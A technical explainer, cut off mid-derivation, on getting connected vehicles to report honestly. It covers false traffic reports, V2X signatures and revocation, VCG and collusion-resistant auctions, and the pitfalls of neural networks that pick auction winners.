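# Getting vehicles to report honestly: auctions, contracts, Stackelberg pricing and learned incentives

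## What vehicles report, why they misreport, and how incentives work

A connected vehicle exchanges data by radio with other vehicles, roadside equipment and internet servers. Engineers call this exchange V2X, short for vehicle-to-everything. Much of its value comes from what vehicles report. A car that has just skidded can warn the cars behind it, and a city can buy camera footage from passing taxis instead of installing its own cameras. The platform is the party that collects the reports and sets the rewards. It can be a road operator, a navigation service, or a server that trains a shared model.

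Some drivers and owners gain when their vehicles report falsely. An incentive mechanism is a rule for paying, penalising or trusting vehicles according to what they report, designed so that drivers and owners gain most from honest reports. A "lying vehicle" is shorthand for one whose driver, owner or software makes it send something false.

### Four kinds of report

An event report describes something on the road. A driver taps a crash icon in a navigation app, or a car's software reports ice on a bridge after the wheels slip. An honest report can become false within hours as conditions change. Google Maps prompts users to confirm a hazard and normally drops the report if nobody does, according to McNeal (2026), in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*. In October 2026 a glitch kept old reports on the map for hours or even days, apparently in particular areas such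 as Chicago.

A cost or capacity report describes the vehicle itself. Suppose a platform asks parked cars to lend their processors for ten minutes, and each car reports the lowest payment it would accept. A car that would use 4 cents of battery charge can report 9 cents. It can also offer computing power it can't spare.

Quality reports describe the data a vehicle hands over or a model it has helped train. In federated learning, each vehicle trains a copy of a shared model on its own images and sends back only the changes to the model, called an update. For a pothole detector, a vehicle might report that it trained on 5,000 sharp daylight images, which the platform never sees.

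A rating is one vehicle's judgment of another. For example, car B receives an ice warning from car A, crosses the bridge, finds it dry and gives A a low rating. Platforms combine such ratings into a reputation, a score that affects a vehicle's later pay, influence or access. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) includes a scheme in which roadside equipment computes a sender's reputation from the trust values of the vehicles that check its messages. Under *IPEK* (2026), a scheme aimed at dishonest insiders, a vehicle loses the credentials it needs to stay in the network once its score has been below a threshold for several rounds in a row. Waiting several rounds slows the response to dishonest vehicles, but without the wait a single burst of negative ratings could evict an honest one.

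The next car to cross a bridge can check a report of ice there, but only a vehicle's owner knows the lowest payment they would accept. A rule that gets owners to state that price honestly may therefore do nothing to make reports of road conditions honest.

### Selfish motives, malicious motives and some real cases

A selfish vehicle misreports, shirks or free-rides when doing so raises its own payoff within the system. It might overstate its cost, collect a training fee for returning an almost unchanged model, or receive other vehicles' warnings without sending any. The platform can change this behaviour by changing the payoffs.

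The owner of a malicious vehicle gains from the harm or confusion that its false reports cause. The owner may want to empty a road, hurt a competitor or discredit the service. Rewards alone may not prevent this, since a payment for accuracy would have to exceed the owner's gain, and the platform does not know how large that gain is. Faults, such as a misaligned sensor, also cause false reports, but without any motive. In that case, a payment can at most persuade the owner to have the sensor repaired.

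Real people do not always fit the two labels. Lake Tahoe News (2016) and, in more detail, the Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* describe Timothy Connor, a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland. Nearby roadworks had sent several hundred extra cars an hour down Connor's street, many of them guided by Waze, Google's navigation app. Every rush hour, Connor reported a false wreck, speed trap or other blockage there. "It didn't do much," Connor recalled, and Waze shut the account out within two weeks. A company spokeswoman said the next ten drivers to pass a fake accident would report that it was not there.

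Connor's wish for a quiet street was selfish in the everyday sense, but for incentive design his case is closer to malicious misreporting. He benefited from other drivers believing his report, and the app could neither give nor withhold that benefit. A few points for accuracy would hardly have made up for the traffic. Waze removed him as a user instead of trying to offer a larger reward.

The spokeswoman's defence works only where honest drivers follow soon after. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2015) tested it on the live service, using empty roads and mostly the small hours to avoid misleading anyone. Waze accepted invented events at more than 50 locations and kept each on the map for about half an hour. Google Maps also displayed invented accidents and roadworks from Waze without verifying them. *Exploiting Social Navigation*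 (Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, 2014) used a small group of simulated drivers to fake a traffic jam on a university campus in Haifa, and Waze changed its suggested route to avoid it. This is a Sybil attack, in which one person controls many apparent participants and so outvotes the real ones. Both tests are more than a decade old and don't show what Waze or Google Maps would accept today.

People can file a false report without pressing a button. MyNorthwest described how the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones in a small wagon along a nearly empty street in Berlin. Google Maps treated the phones as slow-moving traffic and turned the street from green to red within minutes. The phones' positions were accurate, but the inference that each phone belonged to a driver was false.

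### What a signature proves

Navigation apps run on phones, but the networks that carmakers and governments have designed for safety warnings use dedicated hardware and much stricter identity checks. *Applications of Game Theory in Vehicular Networks* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual parts. Each vehicle has an on-board unit with sensors, a computer and a radio. Roadside units along roads and at intersections broadcast road information and pass safety reports to the core network. A trusted authority manages credentials and can expel vehicles that send fake messages. Newer designs add edge servers, computers placed close to the road to give vehicles quick answers, with a cloud data centre behind them.

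In the American design, a vehicle broadcasts its time, position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second. Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018) explained in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* how receivers decide whether to accept such a message. The sender signs it with a secret key stored in secure hardware. The receiver verifies the signature using the matching public key and the certificate an authority has issued for that key. An outsider without a certified key cannot produce a signature that passes, and nobody can alter a message in transit without invalidating its signature.

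A valid signature proves that the holder of a certified key sent the message, but not that the message is true. A vehicle signs whatever its software passes to the key, so a car cruising at a steady speed can sign a statement that it is braking hard, and every receiver's check will succeed. Brecht and colleagues listed "authenticated bogus messages" among the threats their system had to counter. They saw the major risk as drivers getting too many false warnings and switching the equipment off, which would ruin a system that needs most vehicles to take part.

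Anyone with a receiver could track a vehicle that signed every message under one fixed certificate. Vehicles therefore sign under pseudonyms, which are temporary certificates that do not reveal the owner. The American design gives each vehicle a batch of 20 to 40 that are valid for a week, according to *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020), and the vehicle may switch among them about every five minutes. A fleet of 300 million vehicles would need about 300 billion certificates a year. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) explains that several separate organisations would have to collude to identify a vehicle. European policy also requires short-lived pseudonyms for routine messages.

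Pseudonyms protect honest drivers' privacy, but they also make it hard to hold a vehicle's past false reports against it. Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Enhancing Trust Management System for Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning Methods*, noted that a platform has to compute trust repeatedly for the same vehicle under different identities. Any reward that depends on reputation needs a way to carry a vehicle's score from one pseudonym to the next without revealing the driver's identity.

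### Detection, reporting and revocation

Standards bodies use the term "misbehaviour" for sending false or misleading information, whether deliberately or not. The European institute ETSI set out a procedure for reporting it in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026). Software in each vehicle compares incoming messages with the vehicle's own sensor readings, map and other data. If a message looks wrong, the vehicle may write a misbehaviour report, which it signs, encrypts and uploads when it next has a suitable connection. A central Misbehaviour Authority analyses the reports and decides how to respond, for example by revoking the suspect sender's certificates.

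A misbehaviour report is itself a rating of another vehicle, so a dishonest vehicle could use one to smear a rival. ETSI therefore requires each report to contain the original suspicious message with its certificate, so the authority can confirm that the accused vehicle sent it and rerun the check that raised the alarm. This works well for contradictory data, such as a stated position that jumps a kilometre in a tenth of a second, but less well for a plausible lie about ice, because the message proves only that somebody made the claim. The European system's certificate policy still defers the requirements for misbehaviour reporting to a future release.

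An authority can revoke a vehicle's certificates actively or passively. In the active form, which Brecht and colleagues designed for the United States, the authority circulates a list of revoked devices, and vehicles reject messages from any device on it. One entry cancels a vehicle's whole batch of pseudonyms. In the passive form, the offender keeps its current certificates until they expire and then cannot get new ones, and nobody warns the other vehicles. *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* (2020) described this as the mechanism then in use. *Efficient, Scalable, and Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in VANETs* (2018) called the delay before the certificates expire an unacceptable window of vulnerability.

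Active lists also leave a gap, because two cars on a highway may meet and separate before either receives notice of a revocation. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) attributes this problem to the design of the credential system, so better detection software alone cannot fix it.

Revocation is also a crude penalty. It comes late, requires strong evidence, and in the original American design is permanent, even for a car that only needs a new sensor. It is of little use against a vehicle that overstates its costs by a few cents or trains a model carelessly. Payments and reputation can address these smaller offences, and can take effect before the damage occurs.

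### The basic terms of incentive design

Game theory studies situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A platform and the vehicles it pays are in such a situation, and the difficulty for the platform is that the vehicles have information it lacks. A vehicle's private type is what it knows about itself that the platform does not, such as its cost or the quality of its sensors. A hidden action is effort or care that the platform cannot observe directly, such as wiping the camera lens or actually running the training.

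A platform buys short clips of road footage from vehicles. It asks each vehicle for its cost per clip, buys from all that state 10 cents or less, and pays each the amount it stated. A vehicle whose true cost is 4 cents makes no profit if it reports that cost, but makes 6 cents if it states 10. A vehicle's deviation gain is the most it can add to its profit by lying instead of telling the truth, which here is 6 cents. Papers on learned auctions call this quantity regret.

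Now suppose the platform fixes a price of 7 cents in advance, buys from every vehicle that states a cost of 7 or less, and pays each one 7. The vehicle with a cost of 4 gains 3 cents by telling the truth. It would gain the same 3 cents by stating 6, and it would lose the sale by stating 8. A vehicle with a cost of 9 gets nothing if it is truthful, but if it states 7 or less, it sells at 7 and loses 2 cents. No vehicle can gain by lying, so the deviation gain is zero.

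In symbols, write $u(\hat c; c)$ for the payoff of a vehicle whose true cost is $c$ and whose stated cost is $\hat c$. A rule is incentive compatible about costs if

$$u(c; c) \ge u(\hat c; c) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and } \hat c,$$

which means that no vehicle can gain by misstating its cost. It is individually rational if $u(c; c) \ge 0$, so that an honest vehicle does not lose by taking part. The deviation gain is $\max_{\hat c} u(\hat c; c) - u(c; c)$. The fixed price of 7 cents passes both tests. Some rules make truth the best choice whatever the other vehicles do, as this one does. Others do so only as long as the rest are honest, which is a weaker promise on a road that liars also use.

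The term "incentive compatible" is informative only when we specify what the vehicle is reporting. Suppose that 1 of the 4 cents goes on cleaning the lens. A vehicle that skips the cleaning still receives 7 cents and keeps an extra cent, while the platform gets a blurred clip. Under the fixed price, a vehicle loses nothing by reporting its cost honestly, but it still has no incentive to clean the lens.

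### How a platform can learn a price

The price of 7 cents was arbitrary. A platform that knew the distribution of costs across vehicles could calculate a good price. Otherwise, it can learn one by trial and error, and reinforcement learning is the standard method.

If the platform sets a new price each minute, the state is what it observes beforehand: the hour, the number of vehicles nearby, and the stretches of road that still lack footage. The action is the price it picks. The reward is a number that scores the result, here the value of the clips minus the payments. The policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, for instance "at rush hour with many cars nearby, offer 5 cents".

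Suppose a clip is worth 10 cents to the platform. At a price of 5 cents three vehicles sell, and the reward is 3 × 5 = 15. At 7 cents six sell, for a reward of 6 × 3 = 18. At 9 cents a seventh joins, but the platform keeps only 1 cent on each clip and the reward falls to 7. The platform knows none of these figures in advance. It tries prices, records the rewards and shifts its policy towards the prices that did well in each state, while still testing others now and then. Because a price can also affect later minutes, the usual aim is the expected value of a discounted sum,

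$$R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward in minute $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

Traffic has far too many states for a table of average rewards, so deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network to choose the action. Xu and colleagues described combining DRL with auctions, contracts and Stackelberg games, in which a leader sets a price and followers respond. They also warned that shifting data and model updates can make the learned strategies unstable.

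The reward in this example measures the number of clips and the money paid for them, but not honesty. If blurred clips score as well as sharp ones, training will settle on a price that buys blurred clips. To reward honest reports, the platform needs later evidence that they were true, and the four kinds of report differ widely in how much evidence they leave.

| Kind of report | Road example | What the platform can check afterwards | What usually stays hidden |
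|---|---|---|---|
| Observed event | Ice on a bridge | Confirmations from later drivers, traffic speeds, roadside cameras | Events that end before anyone else passes |
| Private cost or capacity | The least a parked car would accept for lending its processor | Capacity, in part: whether the car finished the task on time | The true cost to the owner |
| Quality of data or of a model update | An update to a pothole detector | How the shared model performs on the platform's own test images with the update added | The images behind the update, and the care that went into it |
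| Rating of another vehicle | "Car A's ice warning was false" | The original signed message, and whether other raters agree | Grudges, and deals between raters |

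## Auctions: paying vehicles so that they state their true costs

A fixed price gives vehicles no reason to lie about their costs, but the platform must first find a good one. In an auction, the vehicles' bids set the price. A platform that buys from vehicles runs a reverse auction, in which sellers compete instead of buyers. Each vehicle states the lowest payment it would accept, and the platform buys from the cheapest.

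*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) points out that paying each winner its bid would again reward overstated costs. Each vehicle would have to guess its rivals' bids to decide how much to add to its true cost, so the cheapest vehicle may guess wrong and lose to a more expensive one. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a payment rule under which bidders don't need to guess.

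### A price set by the lowest losing bid

A platform needs clips from two of four vehicles, whose true costs are 2, 4, 5 and 8 cents. It buys from the two lowest bidders and pays each of them the lowest losing bid. If all four bid their true costs, the vehicles with costs of 2 and 4 cents win. Each receives 5 cents, so they make profits of 3 cents and 1 cent.

The table shows what happens when one vehicle lies and the other three are honest.

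| True cost | Stated cost | Result | Profit from lying | Profit from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Wins and receives 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.90 | Wins and receives 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | Loses to the vehicle with a cost of 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | Wins and receives 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | Wins and receives 4 | −4 | 0 |

The winning vehicle's payment depends on another vehicle's bid, so changing its own bid can only affect whether it wins. Bidding above its true cost can only make it lose a profitable sale, and bidding below can only make it win an unprofitable one. This holds whatever the others bid, so no vehicle needs to find out its rivals' costs. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, count this among the design's main virtues, because effort spent studying competitors is wasted from society's point of view.

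### Deriving the VCG payment

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends this idea to cases where the platform chooses among combinations of vehicles and tasks. Let $S$ be a possible choice of winners and tasks, $v(S)$ its value to the platform, and $c_i(S)$ its cost to vehicle $i$, which is zero if $i$ does nothing. The vehicles state costs $\hat c_i$, and the platform picks the choice $S^*$ that maximises stated welfare:

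$$v(S) - \sum_i \hat c_i(S).$$

Next, the platform solves the same problem as if vehicle $i$ were absent. Call the highest welfare it can reach that way $W_{-i}$. It pays vehicle $i$

$$p_i = v(S^*) - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat c_j(S^*) - W_{-i}.$$

This is the difference that vehicle $i$'s presence makes to everyone else. Subtracting the true cost gives the vehicle's profit:

$$p_i - c_i(S^*) = \Big[ v(S^*) - c_i(S^*) - \sum_{j \ne i} \hat c_j(S^*) \Big] - W_{-i}.$$

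Vehicle $i$ cannot change $W_{-i}$, which depends only on the other vehicles' bids. It can affect the bracket only by changing which $S^*$ the platform picks. The bracket is total welfare, counted with $i$'s true cost. If $i$ bids truthfully, the platform maximises that quantity, so no lie can give $i$ a higher profit. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, describes this as aligning each participant's incentives with the social goal. An honest vehicle's profit is also never negative, because the platform could always have chosen the best option that leaves $i$ out.

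In the four-vehicle example, any two clips have the same value, so only costs matter. Without the vehicle that costs 2 cents, the platform would use those that cost 4 and 5 cents, for a total of 9 cents. That vehicle is paid this total minus the other winner's cost, or 9 − 4 = 5 cents. The vehicle that costs 4 cents also receives (2 + 5) − 2 = 5 cents. *Physics-grounded Mechanism Design for Spectrum Sharing between Passive and Active Users* (2026) splits the same kind of payment into compensated cost and "information rent", the extra amount that the buyer pays because it does not know the cost. Here the rents are 5 − 2 = 3 cents and 5 − 4 = 1 cent.

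The platform pays 10 cents for work that costs 6. Ausubel and Milgrom present a theorem showing that, under weak assumptions about the possible bids, VCG is the only rule based on direct reports that makes truthful reporting the best choice whatever others do, always picks the most efficient outcome, and involves no payments to or from losers. A platform that wants to pay less therefore has to give up at least one of these properties.

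### When vehicles also report their quality

The proof concerns costs, which the reporting vehicle bears. If a vehicle makes a false claim about quality, however, the platform bears the loss.

Suppose the platform needs one clip, and a clip is worth 10 cents times its quality, which ranges from 0 to 1. Vehicle A's clip has quality 0.5, vehicle B's has quality 0.8, and each vehicle's cost is 3 cents. A would add 5 − 3 = 2 cents of welfare and B would add 8 − 3 = 5 cents. If both are honest, B wins and receives the value of its clip minus the welfare A would have added, which is 8 − 2 = 6 cents, for a profit of 3 cents.

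Suppose A claims a quality of 1.0. Its apparent contribution rises to 10 − 3 = 7, so it wins. If payment is based on claimed quality, A receives 10 − 5 = 5 cents and makes a profit of 2 cents, whereas it would have earned nothing by reporting honestly. The platform pays 5 cents for a clip worth 5, and total welfare falls from 5 to 2. A risks nothing by exaggerating, even if it knows nothing about B, because whenever a claim of 1.0 wins under this rule, the payment covers A's cost. B has the same incentive, and if both claim 1.0, the platform can't tell which is better.

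If the platform instead pays according to measured quality, it tests the clip on delivery and finds a quality of 0.5. It pays A 5 − 5 = 0 cents, so A does not recover its 3-cent cost. B still receives 6 cents and has nothing to gain from a higher claim. The platform still uses the VCG formula, but with measured quality in place of claimed quality.

Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, give a similar example in which contractors may fail. The job is worth 300 to the client. One contractor has a cost of 100 and a 50% chance of success, but claims to be certain of succeeding. If the auction sets the payment based on that claim, the contractor receives 180 and makes a profit of 80. Under a rule designed by Porter and colleagues, the payment depends on the outcome, so the contractor receives 180 after a success and pays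 120 after a failure. It then receives 30 on average and loses 70 after costs.

Under this rule, an honest contractor can lose money through bad luck. In the same example, the contractor who should win has a cost of 150 and succeeds nine times in ten. It receives 200 after a success and pays 100 after a failure, so it earns 20 on average but loses 250 when it fails. The rule is therefore individually rational only on average. A platform that used it with drivers would need a way to collect what they owe after a failure, such as a deposit.

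### Interdependent values and payment in two stages

Economists call values interdependent when one participant's private information affects what an outcome is worth to another. In the quality example, only A knows how good its camera is, but the platform's payoff depends on it.

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that a truthful rule that always picks the best outcome exists only if private and social "rates of information substitution" match. Roughly, a participant must weigh the different things it knows in the same proportions as society does. In the example, a rise of 0.1 in quality adds as much welfare as a 1-cent fall in cost, but only the cost matters to the vehicle. A and B both have a cost of 3, so they rank every combination of job and payment identically. A rule that uses only their reports therefore can't give B a reason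 to claim a quality of 0.8 without giving A the same reason.

Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, found a way round this. Earlier work had implicitly assumed that participants cannot observe what the outcome turns out to be worth to them. If they can, the platform can collect reports in two stages. Participants first report what they know, and the platform chooses the outcome. They later report what that outcome was worth to them, and only then does the platform settle the payments. Suppose ten drivers use A's clip to choose a route. A reports the clip's quality beforehand, the drivers report afterwards how much time it saved them, and A's payment depends on their reports.

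The second stage is the weak point because a driver's later report affects what A receives but not what the driver receives. The driver therefore gains nothing by lying or by being careful, and one with a grudge against A could underrate the clip without being paid less. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) describes Mezzetti's second-stage guarantee as weak for static settings and credits Nath and Zoeter with a strict version in 2013. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) notes that truth is an equilibrium in Mezzetti's design, meaning that it is best if the others are truthful, whereas in a VCG auction for costs it is best whatever the others do.

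Ramchurn and colleagues avoided a second round of reports by making payments depend on whether the task succeeded. To handle cases where a client and contractor disagree about what counts as success, they combined several participants' opinions of each contractor into one trust score, for example by taking a weighted average. In *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015) later proved that payment after verified execution gives the best allocation if and only if participants' valuations are multilinear, meaning that expected value changes linearly with one participant's chance of success when the others' stay fixed. The formula for combining opinions must meet the same condition, so a weighted average works but a formula that squares someone's opinion does not.

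All of this requires a measurement or an observed outcome. If a patch of ice has melted, the platform may have neither, and would then have to rely on audits or on comparing reports.

### A VCG auction for vehicles that train a shared model

In federated learning, platforms often rely on vehicles to report their own contributions. *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes self-reports of data size or computing capacity as the most straightforward way to evaluate a participant's contribution. *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases a VCG auction on such reports.

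The auction is designed for vehicles that hold unbalanced data. One may have hundreds of images of speed-limit signs and none of warning signs, and a model trained on data from too many such vehicles will recognise warning signs poorly. When it joins, each vehicle declares how many examples it has in each category. In every round it also declares the energy it needs for one pass of training and the condition of its radio link. The server tracks which categories the model has trained on least and gives each vehicle a quality score, which is higher if its data fills those gaps. It then chooses the vehicles, the number of training passes and the bandwidth that maximise total quality minus total energy cost.

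Each winner pays a deposit up front and receives a preset reward after it delivers its update, which discourages it from dropping out halfway. The deposit formula contains the preset reward, so the two cancel. What remains is the VCG payment:

$$\text{net pay} = \text{quality score} + \text{others' welfare with the vehicle} - \text{welfare without it}.$$

Tan and colleagues give a proof that in each round a vehicle does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by lying, and that an honest vehicle does not lose by taking part. The argument is standard for the energy and radio figures, because the vehicle bears those costs itself. The proof has a gap for the data, because it values the choice resulting from a lie at the vehicles' true quality, while the server calculates the deposit from a score based on the vehicle's own declaration. A vehicle that inflates the score therefore raises its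 own pay by the same amount, as A did by claiming 1.0.

The paper also argues that such lies should not be profitable because vehicles don't know what data the others hold or which vehicles the server chose in the previous round, so they cannot predict which categories will be short. This uncertainty makes the most profitable lie hard to find, but it does not make the truth more profitable than every lie. Exaggerating a single category is risky, since the formula lowers the value of each image in it if the vehicle exaggerates too much. But just as A could profit from exaggerating without knowing B's quality, a vehicle here can profit from lying without a forecast. The score adds up the value of every category a vehicle lists, with a bonus for variety, so a vehicle that holds only speed-limit signs can raise its score in practically any round by inventing some warning signs and some prohibition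 signs.

The experiments measure learning and do not test honesty, since no simulated vehicle lies. Tan and colleagues tested the scheme on images of handwritten digits, clothing and traffic signs, and on small photographs, splitting each dataset unevenly among the vehicles in two ways. In most tests the server chose 10 of 100 vehicles per round. For traffic signs, which had only 4,170 training images in three categories, it chose 4 of 20.

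| Traffic-sign test | Auction | Random selection | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, first split | 81.5% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| Final accuracy, second split | 83.3% | 77.6% | 77.3% |
| Rounds to reach 80% accuracy, first split | 150 | 198 | Not reached |
| Rounds to reach 80% accuracy, second split | 144 | 194 | Not reached |

According to the paper's introduction, accuracy was up to 61% higher than with the alternatives, but the largest relative gap among its reported final accuracies is about 52% (83.3% against 54.7% for a method that groups similar vehicles). Energy savings varied widely. To reach 80% accuracy on clothing images under the second split, the auction used about a third of the energy of the best alternative. To reach 70% on traffic signs, it used 97 units against 100 under the first split and 68 against 78 under the second. These results depend on true declarations.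 If the declarations were false, the server would balance categories that don't match the vehicles' actual data.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

Even for costs alone, the VCG proof depends on conditions that vehicles may not meet. Nisan's version assumes independent private values, meaning that each participant's payoff depends on its own information and not on anyone else's. Suppose four vehicles bid to film a district without knowing how bad the traffic is. The lowest bidder may be the one that most underestimated the congestion. It could have learned something about its own cost from the others' bids, so its best bid depends on what its rivals know.

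The platform must also find the exact best set of winners. Suppose it needs footage of a northern and a southern stretch of road. A van will film both for 10 cents but won't film just one. One car can film the north for 4 cents and another can film the south for 7. The van is the cheapest option, at 10 cents against 11 for the two cars. To save time, the platform might take the lowest bidder first and then fill the gap, which selects the two cars. The van can then win the whole job by stating a cost of 3.90 cents. The VCG formula, applied with the same shortcut, pays it 11 cents, the cost of the two cars. The van gains 1 cent by lying, whereas with an exact search lying would have gained it nothing. Neural networks that pick winners raise the same problem, since they too can miss the best set.

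Exact searches can be too slow for vehicles passing an intersection. Ramchurn and colleagues proved their general allocation problem NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their program handled 6 tasks and 50 participants within a minute, but took hours with 8 tasks and 70 participants. To calculate payments, a VCG platform must also solve the problem again for each winner, with that winner left out.

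VCG payments can also exceed the platform's budget. With a budget of 9 cents, the platform in the first example could not pay the 10 it owes, even though the work costs only 6. Tu and colleagues list budget balance, under which total payments stay within a given budget, as a separate property from truthfulness. Vickrey saw this as the basic drawback for an agency that buys from suppliers and sells to customers, because the agency would have to pay out more than it took in. The proof also assumes that money adds directly to a vehicle's payoff, which may not be true of points in an app.

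The standard guarantee of truthful bidding covers a single round. Under Tan and colleagues' scheme, each selection lowers a vehicle's later quality scores by 5%, to give others a turn. A vehicle might therefore overstate its energy cost to lose a less profitable round and save its score for a better one, and a single-round proof does not rule this out. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) extends VCG to an endless series of rounds in which each choice affects later rounds. Bidding truthfully then maximises a bidder's average payoff over time, provided the platform calculates the best long-run policy.

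### False names and bidding rings

The proof also assumes that each bidder acts alone and under one name. Ausubel and Milgrom used spectrum licences to show how badly VCG can fail otherwise, and the same failure can occur in the road example. If everyone is honest, the van wins and receives 11 cents. If the two cars, which would otherwise lose, each bid zero, they win. Under the formula, the platform pays each of them 10 cents, because it would have to hire the van for 10 if either car were absent. The platform now pays 20 cents in total, and the cars make profits of 6 and 3.

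One owner could do this with both cars by registering them under different names. Under a single name, the owner would receive only 10 cents for work that costs 11. Because vehicles hold many pseudonyms for privacy, the platform needs a way to count each bidder once without learning who it is. Ausubel and Milgrom showed that these weaknesses disappear if every bidder treats the items as substitutes. If the van offered 5 cents for each stretch separately, the trick would fail because the southern car would receive 5 cents for work that costs it 7.

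A simpler kind of collusion works even then. In the four-vehicle auction, the vehicle with a cost of 5 earns nothing. If it stays out, the lowest losing bid rises from 5 to 8, and the two winners together receive 6 cents more, which they can share with it. Taxi drivers who talk over a radio could easily arrange this.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2018) designed a payment scheme for such drivers in *An Incentive Mechanism for Crowd Sensing with Colluding Agents*. The platform has a fixed budget for several rounds of data collection. Each driver has a threshold, the lowest payment they will accept, and bids a threshold in every round. The platform keeps a record of each driver's lowest bid so far, so nobody can raise a bid later. It offers everyone it selects the same payment, either the lowest bid or the remaining budget divided by the remaining rounds, whichever is less. It selects the lowest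 bidders first and breaks ties by a fixed order that all drivers know.

The fixed order is meant to break up collusion among drivers. Suppose three drivers each have a threshold of 10 cents, and the platform has 60 cents for three rounds. If the drivers are honest, the platform can buy two clips per round, six in total. If all three agree to ask for 20 cents, it can afford only one clip per round, and the first driver in the order gets all the money. The second and third earn nothing, so each has a reason to break the agreement and bid lower. The cap on each round's payment also stops drivers from refusing early offers in the hope that the platform will spend everything at the end.

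Xu and colleagues proved that honesty is a "perfect cooperative equilibrium" when all thresholds are equal. Each driver then earns at least as much as the most they could get by acting selfishly while the others responded in their own best interests. The platform collects as much data as if it had known the thresholds. But the model includes only the platform's payments to drivers. If the first driver passed some of the 60 cents to the other two, the ring might stay together, and the platform would then get three clips instead of six.

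When thresholds differ, no mechanism can ensure that honesty is an equilibrium of this kind. If one driver would accept 10 cents and another wants 20, the first can ask for just under 20. The proof is for a platform that always gets the most data for its budget, paying each driver exactly their threshold when the budget is tight. A fixed price offered to everyone avoids this problem because no bid or agreement among drivers can change it, but the platform may leave money unspent or buy too little data.

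Xu and colleagues then measured how much data their scheme collects with unequal thresholds, as a share of what a platform that knew every threshold could buy. They compared it with BEACON, an earlier mechanism that assumes drivers act alone. In a simulation with five drivers, five rounds and budgets from 20 to 3,000, their scheme collected 82.94% on average and BEACON 46.63%. For a more realistic test, they estimated thresholds from the surge prices of about 5,000 ride-hailing cars over 11 days. With 50 cars and six rounds, their scheme collected 96.21% and BEACON 63.08%. Both tests simulated the drivers' bidding and counted every accepted task as one data point, whatever the quality of the sensor reading.

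## Auctions in which a neural network chooses or pays

A platform that buys road footage through a VCG auction needs to know what each clip is worth, find the best set of winners and work out what to pay them. A neural network can do any of these jobs. Which job it does determines whether the auction still prevents vehicles from gaining by lying about their costs.

Estimating values is the safest use of a neural network in an auction. Suppose a network predicts from the traffic and weather that a clip of the northern stretch is worth 10 cents, and the platform then runs an ordinary VCG auction. If the clip is really worth 6 cents, the platform may buy footage it doesn't need. But the proof that honest bidding is optimal in a VCG auction still applies, because it holds for any value the platform puts on a clip, as long as the prediction doesn't depend on the vehicle's own bid. Retraining the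 network on past bids would violate that condition, because a vehicle could then adjust its bid today to influence later predictions.

### A network that chooses the winners

Suppose the platform needs one clip, which would cost vehicle A 2 cents to provide and vehicle B 4 cents. A network picks the winner, and the platform pays by the VCG formula. Because of a flaw left by training, when B bids 4 cents, the network rejects a bid of 2 from A but accepts a bid of 3. A earns nothing if it bids its true cost. If it bids 3 instead, it wins and the platform pays it 4 cents, the cost of using B, so A makes a profit of 2 cents by lying.

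The flaw also hurts B when both vehicles are honest. B wins, but the formula pays it only 2 cents because A could have done the job for that. B loses 2 cents, so the auction is no longer individually rational either.

A profits by making a false bid that steers a flawed search to the best choice, as the van did with a hand-written shortcut. Nisan and Amir Ronen showed in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* that, in auctions of combinations of items and many cost-minimisation problems, essentially every reasonable shortcut makes VCG payments open to manipulation. One safe kind of shortcut is to fix a limited list of possible outcomes before the bids arrive, then choose the one that is best according to the bids.

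No other payment rule can rescue the flawed network. Let $t_2$ be what A receives after bidding 2 and $t_3$ what it receives after bidding 3, while B's bid stays at 4. A vehicle with a cost of 2 will be honest only if $t_2 \ge t_3 - 2$, since a bid of 3 would win it the job. A vehicle with a cost of 3 will be honest only if $t_3 - 3 \ge t_2$. Together these require

$$3 \le t_3 - t_2 \le 2,$$

which is impossible.

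The network violates monotonicity, which requires that a vehicle that wins with one bid also wins with any lower bid if the other bids stay the same. Roger Myerson showed in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) that when each bidder has a single private number, such as a cost, payments can make a choice rule truthful if and only if the rule is monotone. To make a monotone rule truthful, the platform pays each winner its critical payment, the highest bid with which it would still have won.

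The argument also covers rules that pick winners partly at random. Let $q(b)$ be a vehicle's chance of winning with a bid of $b$, and let $\bar b$ be the highest bid the platform allows. The expected payment is

$$p(b) = b\,q(b) + \int_b^{\bar b} q(z)\,dz.$$

If a vehicle with a true cost of $c$ bids a higher amount $b$, its expected profit changes by

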